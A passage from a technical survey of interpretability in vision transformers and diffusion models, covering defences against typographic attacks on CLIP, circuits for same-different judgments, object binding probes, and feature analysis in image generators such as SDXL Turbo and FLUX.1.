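| Several small texts | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose α to make attack success fall by 90%, so the drop in the second column is part of the experimental setup, and the results are in the other two columns. Blocking large or small texts lowered accuracy on clean images by little more than one point, but blocking text along the border lowered it by seven.

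Steering the same number of random edges lowered attack success much less, and steering edges from outside the circuit could even raise it. These controls are good evidence that the search finds components that matter for the attack. They are weaker evidence that the specific edges matter, because the researchers changed the output of the sending component. As they describe the procedure, that change reaches every component that receives the output, including components outside the circuit, so selecting components instead of edges might have worked equally well.

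In a second experiment, they tried to stop the model from matching harmless photographs to captions with a weapon's name inserted. Steering with the circuit for rifles reduced the rate of these errors from 11.7% to 4.9%. Steering with random edges reduced it to 8.8%, so over a third of the improvement did not depend on using the rifle circuit.

### Dyslexify and the heads that read text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) defend CLIP against typographic attacks by switching off attention heads. To find where information about the written word reaches the class token, they first trained two simple classifiers on that token at each layer, one to predict the object in the picture and one to predict the word. Accuracy for objects rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for words stayed low in the first half, then rose steeply to over 99% by the end in every model. Accuracy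 tended to rise after attention blocks and fall after MLP blocks, so they looked only at attention heads.

They wrote text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, what share of the class token's attention to patches fell on the text. In the Base-size model, most heads showed no preference, and the few with very high scores were all in the second half of the network. The program then goes through the heads in order of this score and works as follows:

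1. It switches the head off and measures accuracy on ImageNet-100 (100 of ImageNet's classes), with and without misleading words.
2. If accuracy on the attacked images doesn't improve, it turns the head back on and skips it.
3. It stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten skips in a row.

Switching a head off sets its contribution to the class token to zero, but the patch tokens still receive its output. The final set never contained more than 10.1% of the heads. In five sizes of OpenCLIP, accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 images rose by 17 to 22 points, while accuracy on clean images changed by less than one point. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three sets of real photographs that contain misleading words. This result is more convincing because the program had not used those photographs to choose the heads.

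Hufe and colleagues also showed that these heads pass on information about the written word. A head with no information to add can use the class token as an attention sink. Attacks became less effective when they forced the chosen heads to attend to the class token, and more effective when they forced them to attend to the patches. In the Base model, the highest-scoring head normally attends more to the patches without intervention when a picture contains text. It also did this for some ordinary ImageNet photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices.

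For the Large model, they compared their method with Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra token for CLIP's text encoder. The table gives accuracy.

| Test images | Unprotected | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100, real misleading words | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling, real misleading words | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| PAINT, real misleading words | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
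| ImageNet-100, clean | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Food-101, clean | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft, clean | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

Neither method is better in every case, but Dyslexify needs no training and also worked on a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. Misleading words had lowered that model's accuracy by up to 22 points, and switching off the heads recovered up to 19.

### Comparing the two defences

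Dyslexify is the more practical defence. It chooses one set of heads per model, which works for any word, and the protected model takes no longer to run. Vi-CD searches for a new circuit for each word by testing edges one by one, and the model has to subtract directions every time it runs. The defender also has to know in advance which word the attacker will write, such as "espresso", and most defenders don't. The accuracy figures don't show which method blocks attacks better, because Żukowska and colleagues used all of ImageNet's classes and Hufe and colleagues used 100.

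Vi-CD may have an advantage over Dyslexify in larger systems. Vision-language models such as LLaVA read the patch tokens of CLIP's encoder, and Dyslexify leaves the written word in those tokens, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge. Vi-CD's steering changes the patch tokens as well, but its developers haven't tested it in such a system.

This difference also helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Hufe and colleagues found text-reading heads only in the second half of the network, while Żukowska and colleagues could block attacks by steering early layers alone. Presumably the early layers recognise letters and words within the patches and the late heads carry the result to the class token, so interrupting either step would stop the attack.

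Neither defence has been tested against an attacker who tries to get around it. Such an attacker could try a few hundred words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works. Hufe and colleagues argue that this kind of test isn't feasible because one can't follow gradients through the choice of a word, but the search doesn't need gradients.

Dyslexify also claims to be the first work, to its authors' knowledge, to address typographic attacks on CLIP through causal interventions. But Rajaram and colleagues had pruned CLIP's text neurons for the same purpose in a 2023 workshop paper, and Joseph and colleagues had suppressed SAE features for written words earlier in 2025. Dyslexify contributes a simple method that works on ViTs of many sizes and requires no training.

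### Whether a smaller circuit is easier to understand

Researchers usually treat a small circuit as a good one because they assume fewer parts are easier to understand. Some had found that language models trained with mostly zero weights have compact, readable circuits. *Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested the assumption on DeiT-III, a ViT-B/16 trained with labels. Zhang removed up to 70% of the trained model's weights, choosing those with the smallest size times typical input, and then briefly retrained the model to recover accuracy. Top-1 accuracy fell from 83.7% to 80.4%.

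For each of 100 classes, Zhang learned a mask that turned components of each model on or off, replacing the activation of any component that was off with its average. Training rewarded masks that left few components on but still let the model recognise the class.

| Model | Edges in the circuit | Components in the circuit | Circuit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.4% | 29.0% | 89.1% |
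| Half the weights removed | 19.9% | 37.8% | 90.8% |
| 70% of the weights removed | 12.9% | 41.6% | 89.6% |

The circuits in the sparsest model had 2.5 times fewer edges but involved more components. Zhang suggests that each component can do less after pruning, so the same task takes more of them. Zhang also warns that the drop in edges is partly automatic, since a pruned network has fewer edges to choose from. The drop may even be entirely automatic. If the percentages refer to the edges of the original network, removing 70% of the weights at random would have left the original circuits with about 9.7%, less than the 12.9% in the new ones.

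Pruning didn't make the parts easier to interpret either. Zhang measured how selectively neurons respond to one class, how consistently they respond within it, and how much the model depends on the most important ones. None of these measures improved consistently with pruning, and the same was true of SAE features in the last layer. Heatmaps of the important pixels improved slightly after light pruning, but at 70% pruning they did worse on the insertion test and better on the deletion test. Zhang pruned a model that was already trained, so a ViT trained with few weights from the start might give different results.

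The same question applies even more strongly to Vi-CD's circuits, because their parts have no labels. A search returns a list of about 200 edges, such as "head 4 in layer 5 to the MLP block in layer 8". Each edge carries a vector of 768 numbers for every patch, and the list doesn't show what those numbers represent. Olah and colleagues expected someone who understands a circuit to predict the effect of editing a weight. Someone who has found a zebra circuit can predict that cutting it will stop the model from recognising zebras, but not whether the model would then accept a horse with painted stripes as a zebra.

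A list like this can show that two classes share most of their processing, and where an engineer could intervene. Many researchers would call that localisation and reserve "explanation" for something that also covers what each part does. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* notes that the field still disagrees even about what should count as a component. Dyslexify goes further than Vi-CD because Hufe and colleagues know where their heads attend, when they become active and what happens without them, but they don't know how the patches come to contain a readable word.

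Żukowska and colleagues propose identifying which neurons carry the meaning within each edge. They also mention datasets in which an image generator changes only one attribute of an object. Given two images that differ only in a zebra's stripes, the same search would return the edges that carry information about stripes, and those edges would already be labelled.

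## How vision transformers judge whether two objects are the same

Researchers can label the parts of a circuit more easily if they know in advance which steps a task requires. They found many language-model circuits by studying narrow tasks of this kind, such as completing a range of years, where changing one word of the input changes one step. Researchers have no agreed list of steps for recognising a zebra, and a zebra in an image can't be swapped as cleanly as a word. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems in *Beyond the Doors of Perception* by training ViTs to judge whether two simple objects are the same.

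### A task with known steps

Each image shows two small objects on a white background. Each object has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, which gives 256 possible objects. The right answer is "same" if the two objects match in both shape and colour, and "different" otherwise. The pixels of each object vary slightly in colour, so a model cannot solve the task by comparing single pixels.

Lepori and colleagues placed each object within exactly one patch of a ViT-B/32 or four patches of a ViT-B/16. They could then treat an object's tokens much as language researchers treat a word, and edit them without changing the other object's.

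A harder version, called relational match-to-sample, shows two pairs of objects. The answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A model has to judge each pair and then compare the two judgments. Children under six struggle with this task.

The researchers compared six ViTs. Five were pre-trained, each with a different method: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2, ImageNet classification, or MAE (masked autoencoding), in which a model learns to reconstruct hidden patches. The sixth had no pre-training. The researchers then trained each model on 6,400 images per task.

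A correct procedure for the two-object task is to extract each object's shape and colour, compare the two shapes and the two colours, and answer "same" if both pairs match. Because the researchers could write down this short procedure beforehand, they could predict how the answer should change if they altered the model's internal representation of one object's colour.

### Attention within and between objects

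Lepori and colleagues sorted the attention heads by how much of an object's attention goes to patches outside that object. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, heads in the first six layers mostly kept attention within an object, unlike most later heads. Attention within an object peaked in layer 3 (counting from 0), and attention from one object to the other peaked in layer 6. In the four-object task, attention within a pair peaked in layer 5, and attention between pairs peaked later. They call the first half of the layers the perceptual stage and the second half the relational stage.

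Raghu and colleagues had found that attention reaches further in the later layers of a ViT, so a shift from short to long range doesn't prove that the model follows the expected steps. The order of the two later peaks in the four-object task is harder to explain by distance alone. After layer 6, most of the objects' attention went to background patches, which the model may have used as registers.

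Individual heads in CLIP fit the same description. One head in layer 1 linked the patches of each object from left to right, one in layer 5 linked all the patches of an object to one another, and one in layer 6 linked the two objects. The researchers had to change the object tokens to find out what they contain.

### Swapping the colour of one object

Ordinary activation patching would replace an object's whole vector, including the information about the object's shape, colour and position. Lepori and colleagues instead used distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the part of the vector that represents one property and replaces only that part.

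Suppose the base image shows an orange cross and a brown cross, so the right answer is "different". A second image, the source, shows a brown star and a green circle, which are also different. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the source image and save the vectors of the brown star at a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the base image up to the same layer and take the vectors of the orange cross.
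3. Replace the colour part of the orange cross with the colour part of the brown star.
4. Run the remaining layers. If the edit changed only the colour, the model should now treat the image as two brown crosses and answer "same".

The third step needs a way to find the colour part, which may be spread over all 768 entries of the vector. DAS learns a rotation R and a mask m of zeros and ones, and computes

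h_new = Rᵀ [ m ⊙ R h_source + (1 − m) ⊙ R h_base ]

The rotation R gives the vector new axes, the mask selects the axes to copy from the source, and Rᵀ rotates the result back. In a two-entry example, let colour lie along (0.6, 0.8) and shape along (0.8, −0.6). If an orange cross has colour 2 and shape 1, its vector is (2.0, 1.0). If a brown star has colour 5 and shape 3, its vector is (5.4, 2.2). Copying only the star's colour into the cross's vector gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (3.8, 3.4). Both entries of the cross's vector change, although its shape stays the same.

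Training adjusts R and m, but not the ViT, until the edits produce the expected answers on 2,000 pairs of images. The researchers then test the edits on new pairs. The expected answer, "same", is wrong for both original images, so copying the source's answer can't produce it. Copying the whole star can't produce it either, because a brown star still differs from a brown cross.

In CLIP and DINOv2, the swaps worked for both colour and shape in the early layers. An object's colour can therefore be changed inside the model without changing its shape. In CLIP, the success rate fell to chance or below from layer 5 onwards, presumably because the model had already used the information or moved it elsewhere. The swaps worked less well in the other models.

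Critics of DAS argue that such a flexible search can find directions that change the model's answer even though the model doesn't normally use them. As a control, Lepori and colleagues took the property from the wrong object in the source image, such as the green circle. These edits produced the expected answer no more often than chance, so the successful swaps probably carried the colour or shape of one particular object.

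### How abstract the comparison is

A model could memorise which pairs of colours match, or it could compare whatever two vectors it receives. To find out which it does, the researchers replaced the colour parts of both objects with the same artificial vector and checked whether the model's answer became "same".

CLIP responded correctly most often when the artificial vector was the sum of two real colour vectors, and less often when it was their average. The edits rarely worked when the researchers sampled each entry of the vector separately from its usual range, and never worked when the vector was completely random. The comparison extends to colours absent from the model's training data, but only if their vectors resemble real ones. Lepori and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat abstract", which seems fair.

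For the four-object task, the researchers also trained a linear classifier to tell from a pair's tokens whether its two objects match, which gave one direction for "same" and one for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair in layer 5 reliably made CLIP treat it as a mismatch, whatever the objects looked like. Adding "same" to a matching pair or "different" to a mismatched one had little effect. The same directions worked in DINOv2 but much less well in the models pre-trained with DINO, MAE or ImageNet labels.

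In later layers of CLIP, the classifier could still decode the same-or-different judgment almost perfectly, but editing the representation of that judgment no longer changed the model's answer. A classifier can therefore decode information from a layer that the rest of the model doesn't use.

### Models without two clear stages

| Pre-training | Images | Two objects | Two pairs | Rendered scenes | Two stages |
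|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400M | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% | yes |
| DINOv2 | 142M | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% | yes, less cleanly |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2M | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% | loosely |
| DINO | 1.28M | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% | no |
| MAE | 1.28M | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% | no |
| None | none | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% | no |

A model doesn't need two clear stages to do well on the kind of images it trained on. The MAE model mixed local and global heads throughout and still scored 93.4% on the harder task (guessing gives 50% on every test). The ImageNet model, which loosely showed the stages, scored lower.

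The stages may matter more for new objects. Lepori and colleagues retrained the models on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, then tested them on the rest. On the four-object task, CLIP scored 98.3% on new combinations and DINOv2 94.7%, while the other three pre-trained models scored 84% to 85%. Models in which the colour and shape swaps worked better also tended to generalise better. But this correlation covers at most six models, and CLIP and DINOv2 also had by far the most pre-training data. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of data, more than the training objective, produces the two stages.

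Changing the training gave more direct evidence. The researchers trained ViTs from scratch on the 32 combinations, adding two extra losses. One rewards the model for storing shape in one half of each object vector and colour in the other. The other loss rewards heads for attending within objects in layers 3 to 5, between objects in layers 6 and 7, and then between pairs where the task needs it. Each cell gives accuracy on familiar combinations, then on new ones.

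| Extra loss | Two objects | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% / 76.0% | 50.1% / 50.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% / 86.1% | 54.4% / 54.1% |
| Staged attention | 93.9% / 92.3% | 50.1% / 50.1% |
| Both | not reported | 94.1% / 77.4% |

Either loss was enough for the two-object task, but the four-object task needed both. With staged attention alone, accuracy on the four-object task rose to 66.1% on the training images but stayed at chance on the test images, which suggests memorisation. Removing the attention loss's reward for attention within objects lowered accuracy by only a few points, while removing its reward for attention between the two objects of a pair brought accuracy back to chance.

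These experiments show that encouraging the two stages helps a ViT learn the task from few examples. They don't show that a model has to find the stages by itself, because the first loss uses shape and colour labels that ordinary training doesn't provide.

### Convnets on the same task

Researchers long regarded same-different judgments as a weakness of convnets. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, found that convnets failed once the images varied too much to memorise. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), which shares several authors with Lepori's later study, compared pre-trained ResNets with ViTs. On unfamiliar kinds of images, CLIP's ResNet did better than the other ResNets but worse than CLIP's ViT. CLIP's ResNets end with an attention layer, so this result doesn't compare a ViT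 with a pure convnet.

The way a convnet learns may matter more than its architecture. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained small convnets on ten versions of the task, each with a different type of shape. With ordinary training, accuracy was close to 50% on most versions. They then used the same images for meta-learning, which looks for starting weights θ from which one small training step solves each version:

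minimise Σ_t L_t( θ − α ∇L_t(θ) )

Here L_t is the error on version t and α is the size of the step. A convnet with six convolutional layers now solved all ten versions almost perfectly. When the researchers left one version out of training and tested on it, accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten. Meta-learning lets a network train on four to ten labelled examples before each test, so these convnets may have had help with the new shapes that ordinary networks don't get.

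Convolution therefore doesn't rule out a general solution. Attention doesn't guarantee one either, since Lepori's ViT without pre-training scored only 80.5% on the easier task and performed at chance on the harder one. Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't examine the networks' activations, so it is unclear whether their convnets also represent objects first and compare them later.

### From coloured shapes to natural images

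Lepori and colleagues also tested the models, without further training, on 1,024 computer-rendered scenes. Each scene shows two objects on a table in a sunlit room, sometimes rotated or partly hidden. Only CLIP succeeded, with 93.9% accuracy. Its attention within and between objects peaked in the same layers as before. DINOv2 also showed the two stages, but its accuracy was 48.0%, so the stages don't guarantee that a model can handle realistic images. The 2023 study suggested that CLIP might have learned something about sameness from captions with phrases such as "two of" that models don't learn from ImageNet labels.

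For these scenes, Lepori and colleagues report attention patterns but no colour or shape swaps. A swap requires the experimenter to know which patches belong to an object, and the simple stimuli guarantee this. In a photograph, the model also has to group the patches of each object, which cognitive scientists call binding, before it can compare objects.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for it in photographs. They trained a probe (a small classifier on a frozen model's activations) to predict from the vectors x and y of two patches whether the patches belong to the same object:

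p = σ( xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b )

The product of the two transformed vectors has the same form as an attention score, so an attention head could in principle compute it. The probe's accuracy was 90.2% for the Large DINOv2, 84.2% for a ViT trained on labels, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different".

In a test image with several red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2 separated the cars best, while later layers increasingly grouped them as one class. This resembles the order in Lepori's experiments, where a model represents each object before it processes the relations between objects.

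It is less clear how much the model uses this information. Li and colleagues conclude that it guides attention, but its correlation with attention weights was only about 0.2. Shuffling the binding part of the vectors between patches lowered the overlap score for outlining separate objects from 35.1% to 28.2%, but shuffling any large part of the vectors might do similar damage. Replacing the binding part with the average for the true object raised the score to 37.0%, which is harder to explain as an effect of general damage. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

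The probe's overall accuracy also hides a weakness on large objects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer depends on the distance d between two patches of the same object, and fitted

P(same | d) = a · e^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3 on the COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 beyond 15 patches, with λ of about 5.5. CLIP showed a similar decline. On another set of photographs, accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5% for objects of two to four patches but 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. Singal, an independent researcher, tested only one layer of CLIP, with one type of probe, but the decline with distance appeared in two datasets and with three types of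 probe in the DINO models.

The objects in Lepori's experiments cover at most four patches, a size at which binding works best. A car or a person in a photograph can cover dozens, and two similar cars are the kind of pair the probe confuses. The perceptual stage therefore probably works less well on photographs, even if the model has the same stages. One could test this by swapping the colour of a large object in a photograph and checking whether the model's comparison changes.

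### Circuits for abstract concepts

Researchers can also look for intermediate steps when they have only a hypothesis about what those steps are. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked how a ViT connects an icon with an abstract word such as "angry". They suggest that the model links the two through concrete things that stand for the idea, such as fire or an upset face. Linguists call this metonymy, as when "the crown" stands for a monarchy.

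Researchers collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 concepts and analysed 3,000 of them. A third of these did not contain the concept's name, a third were mainly the written name, and a third combined the name with pictures. An OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right concept for 74.3% of the icons.

Ding and colleagues trained a transcoder for each layer, with up to 1,024 active features per token. Replacing all twelve MLP blocks with transcoders lowered accuracy only to 72.9%. Chatzoudis and colleagues lost 11.5 points of accuracy in a model of the same size, but they used different images and an eighth as many active features. The extra features probably make the transcoders more accurate but harder to interpret.

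The strength of the connection from feature s to a later feature t is

a_s · (d_s · e_t)

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction it writes to the residual stream and e_t is the direction that t reads. The dot product is fixed after training, like a weight in InceptionV1. However, this formula covers only information that stays within a token, and the researchers average activations over patches. The circuits therefore don't show how attention combines different parts of an icon.

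Circuits traced back from the score for the correct concept contained 162 features on average. Features for colours and simple shapes were the most common in every layer, but features for objects, abstract ideas and text became more common in deeper layers. For icons made of written words, some paths in CLIP went from visual features to text features. Such paths were much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

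The labels on these features should be read with some caution. GPT-5-nano listed what appears in the icons for each concept, and the program chose each feature's labels from that list, leaving out anything absent from the icon. A feature in an "angry" circuit can therefore only get labels that suit angry icons. People judged that 74.6% of the sampled links had a specific relation to the concept, compared with 22.9% when the researchers mismatched labels and concepts. The restricted list probably accounts for some of this difference.

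To test the circuits causally, the researchers added noise to the circuits' features. Moderate noise on features that carried half of the circuit's flow cut the probability of the right concept about sevenfold, while noise on equally many random features outside the circuit had almost no effect. But about 95% of all features are inactive for any one icon, so most of the random features had nothing to contribute. Comparing the circuit with equally active features would have been a stricter test.

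Keeping only the circuit did not preserve the answer, and the score stayed about as low as with a random set of features. It recovered to about half its normal value when the researchers restored the most active 3% of the other features, and to 98% when they restored 4%. Ding and colleagues call this a small complement, but only about 5% of features are active, so 4% is most of what the model was using. When they replaced the circuit with a random set of the same size, the score did not recover even with all the other features restored, so the circuit's features do seem necessary.

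Ding and colleagues acknowledge that icons are simpler than photographs and rely on cultural conventions. Their interventions also can't confirm what the features mean. Adding noise to a "fire" feature tests only whether the model does worse, whereas Lepori's colour swaps test whether it gives a particular new answer. A comparable test would replace the features for fire with those for a heart and check whether the model's answer changes from "angry" to "love".

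## Image generators that mix convolution and attention, and their transformer successors

A text-to-image generator also has to connect words with visual features, but it starts from the words and produces the picture. The best-known generators are diffusion models. The first widely used ones combined convolution with attention, and many newer ones are transformers, so researchers have been able to try the same interpretability methods on both designs.

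### How a diffusion model makes an image

During training, a program takes an image x_0, some random noise ε and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

z_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε

The network receives z_t, t and the image's caption, and learns to predict v = ε − x_0, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise (t = 1) and takes small steps in the opposite direction until t reaches 0:

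z_{t−Δ} = z_t − Δ · v(z_t, t, prompt)

FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 work this way. Older models mix image and noise in other proportions and usually predict the noise, but they repeat a similar step. According to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), early versions of Stable Diffusion typically needed tens of steps, while SDXL Turbo, trained to imitate a slower model, needs one to four. All these models process a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a separate decoder converts the final latent into pixels.

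Diffusion models are harder to interpret than classifiers for two reasons. First, the same weights process almost pure noise in the first step and a nearly finished picture in the last, so a feature may have one role early on and another later. Second, direct logit attribution and the circuit searches on ViTs work backwards from a single number, such as the score for "zebra", but a diffusion model outputs a grid of numbers, none of which is a class score.

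### From the U-Net to joint text-image transformers

Early diffusion models used a U-Net, a convnet that shrinks the grid in several stages and then enlarges it again. Connections carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel added self-attention to their U-Net at the stages where the grid measured 16×16, small enough that full attention took little compute.

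In 2022, Robin Rombach and colleagues added cross-attention between image and text to the latent diffusion model that became Stable Diffusion. The queries come from positions in the image, and the keys and values come from the words of the prompt. The text vectors stay the same throughout the U-Net.

William Peebles and Saining Xie then replaced the U-Net with a transformer. Their Diffusion Transformer (DiT) cuts the latent into patches and processes them much as a ViT does. The noise level determines how much the normalisation layers scale and shift each token's vector. The original DiT generated images from class labels, and some later versions added cross-attention to text.

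In 2024 Patrick Esser and colleagues used a different design, MM-DiT, for Stable Diffusion 3. It puts text and image tokens into one sequence, and every token can attend to every other:

K = [K_text ; K_image], V = [V_text ; V_image]

Information can therefore flow in both directions between the image and the text, and the text vectors change from layer to layer. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) reports 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens for the medium-size Stable Diffusion 3. If all attention scores were equal, only 7.5% of an image token's attention would go to the text, compared with all of it in cross-attention. *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2025) argues that this imbalance suppresses the prompt's influence.

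FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs, has 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. The double-stream blocks use separate weights for text and image tokens and combine the two only in attention, while the single-stream blocks process all tokens with the same weights. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the move from U-Nets to MM-DiT as a paradigm shift, and *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) says modern generators use MM-DiT. But researchers can only inspect models with published weights, and companies with closed generators reveal little about their architecture, so it isn't clear how widely the description applies.

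### Maps that tie words to image regions

Cross-attention gives each word in the prompt a map of the image, brighter where the word gets more attention. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) presented DAAM, a method that enlarges Stable Diffusion's maps to the size of the image and combines them across blocks, heads and denoising steps. They tested the maps for nouns against the outlines of objects and had people rate the maps for other parts of speech.

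Tang and colleagues also used the maps to identify possible causes of bad images. They found that image quality fell when a prompt named two things of the same general kind, such as "a zebra and a giraffe", and that the maps for descriptive adjectives covered too much of the image. The second finding would explain why a colour meant for one object can end up on another.

The evidence that attention maps affect the output is better for U-Nets than for recognition models, where a map can change while the answer stays the same. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that changes the prompt while controlling the cross-attention maps, which preserves the layout of the original picture. The maps therefore help determine where things appear in the picture, although this doesn't prove that every bright spot in a map is important.

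DAAM gives every head equal weight, including heads that have little to do with the word in question. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) instead scores how strongly each head responds to a type of concept and uses those scores to select heads.

### Sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) looked for features in SDXL Turbo. Its U-Net contains eleven groups of transformer layers, which they call transformer blocks. They switched off one block at a time and chose the four whose removal changed the pictures most. They trained an SAE on what each of these blocks adds to the residual stream, using pictures generated from 1.5 million prompts. Generating each picture in a single denoising step avoided the problem of features that change between steps.

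The four blocks seem to have different roles:

- The block down.2.1 sets the composition. Without it, objects change size, position and orientation.
- The block up.0.0 adds local details, such as the buttons on a suit.
- The block up.0.1 adds colour, texture and lighting.
- The block mid.0 is the least clear. Its features often respond to a part of the image or of an object, such as the left side of a face, but changing them has little visible effect.

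Users had already named two of these the "composition" and "style" blocks. Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o label the features of down.2.1 from the pictures that activated them most, then switched on single features with an empty prompt. The CLIP similarity between the resulting pictures and the labels averaged 0.19, compared with 0.12 between the labels and random pictures. Since the labels were written without using the new pictures, this is fair evidence that the features cause what their labels describe. For up.0.1, single features produced pictures with a slightly higher CLIP similarity to the word "texture" than photographs of real textures had.

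They also measured whether changing a feature affects only the region where it is active. For up.0.1, one strong change altered pixels by an average of 125 units in one region and 27 in the other, while for down.2.1 the averages were 148 and 116. The larger change is inside the active region according to the paper's text, but outside it according to the table's caption. The example pictures support the text, so the caption is probably wrong.

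### Moving features from one picture to another

For a more systematic test, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with "bunny" instead of "pig". They outlined the animals with a segmentation program, then generated the bunny again while adding SAE features from the pig and subtracting some of the bunny's own. A good edit should bring the picture closer to the pig prompt, as measured by CLIP, while changing little else.

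They tested nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 hand-checked pairs for each. SAE features gave a better trade-off than single neurons or whole activations for every kind except deleting an object, which often just moved the object elsewhere. Copying whole activations was also highly effective, so the SAE's main advantage is that it allows smaller edits and shows what they consist of.

The program chose most of its features from up.0.1 for edits to colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for other edits. It rarely chose any from down.2.1, even though removing that block changes the whole composition. The design of the test may explain this, because two pictures with the same noise and nearly the same prompt should already have similar compositions.

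The SAEs also worked on images made in four steps, and on the original SDXL, which takes 20 or more. Adding features is more complicated in SDXL because it uses classifier-free guidance, which runs the network once with the prompt and once without, then amplifies the difference. If a tiger-texture feature is added to both runs, its effects cancel out. Surkov and colleagues got the strongest effect by adding the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracting it from the run without.

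SDXL Turbo has no position embeddings for its image grid, but a linear classifier could predict a vector's position from that vector alone, with 96% to 99% accuracy across the four blocks. The convolutions probably pick up this information from the image borders.

Surkov and colleagues did not analyse the convolutional layers between these blocks, so their work shows what the attention-containing parts of a hybrid add, but not whether those layers contain readable grids of weights like those in InceptionV1.

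### ConceptAttention

In a joint transformer, a word map is harder to interpret because the word's vector gradually takes in information from the image. Mapping a word outside the prompt is also hard, because adding it to the sequence would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) solved the second problem for FLUX.1 by adding extra tokens for words such as "cat" and "sky" and processing them with the weights for text. The extra tokens can attend to the image and to one another, but the image and the prompt can't attend to them, so the picture stays the same.

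They then compare vectors after attention instead of plotting attention weights. If o_x is the attention output for an image patch and o_c the output for a concept, the map is

softmax( o_x · o_c ), taken over the concepts

To test it, they added noise to real photographs, ran FLUX.1 on them and compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines. The table gives the share of correctly classified pixels and the overlap with the hand-drawn outlines, first for photographs of one main object and then for photographs that can contain several classes.

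| Method | Model | Correct pixels | Overlap | Overlap, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 (U-Net) | 64.5% | 47.6% | not reported |
| DAAM | SDXL (U-Net) | 78.5% | 64.6% | 11.0% |
| Attention weights | FLUX.1 | 74.9% | 59.9% | 27.0% |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 | 83.1% | 71.0% | 51.4% |
| Patch contributions | CLIP (ViT) | 75.2% | 54.5% | 38.1% |
| Attention weights | DINO (ViT) | 82.0% | 69.4% | not reported |

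Within FLUX.1, attention outputs, which also reflect what a head copies, gave much better maps than attention weights did. But value vectors alone scored only 46%, so the maps need the attention weights as well. The maps were best at a middle noise level and worse for photographs with almost no noise, perhaps because the objects are already mostly determined by then.

DINO, which was trained without captions, came close to ConceptAttention on photographs of single objects. ConceptAttention's larger advantage is that it can separate several named things in one scene. However, Helbling and colleagues tested only segmentation and did not change any activations, so their results show that FLUX.1 represents where an object such as a cat is, but not that it uses this representation to draw the cat.

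*Seg4Diff* (2025) finds strong agreement between words and image regions in layer 9 of an MM-DiT, where different heads attend to different parts of an object. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares the tokens of a prompt's fixed template to the registers of ViTs. If this comparison is right, some of the attention that seems to go to the text has little to do with the user's words.

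### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion transformers

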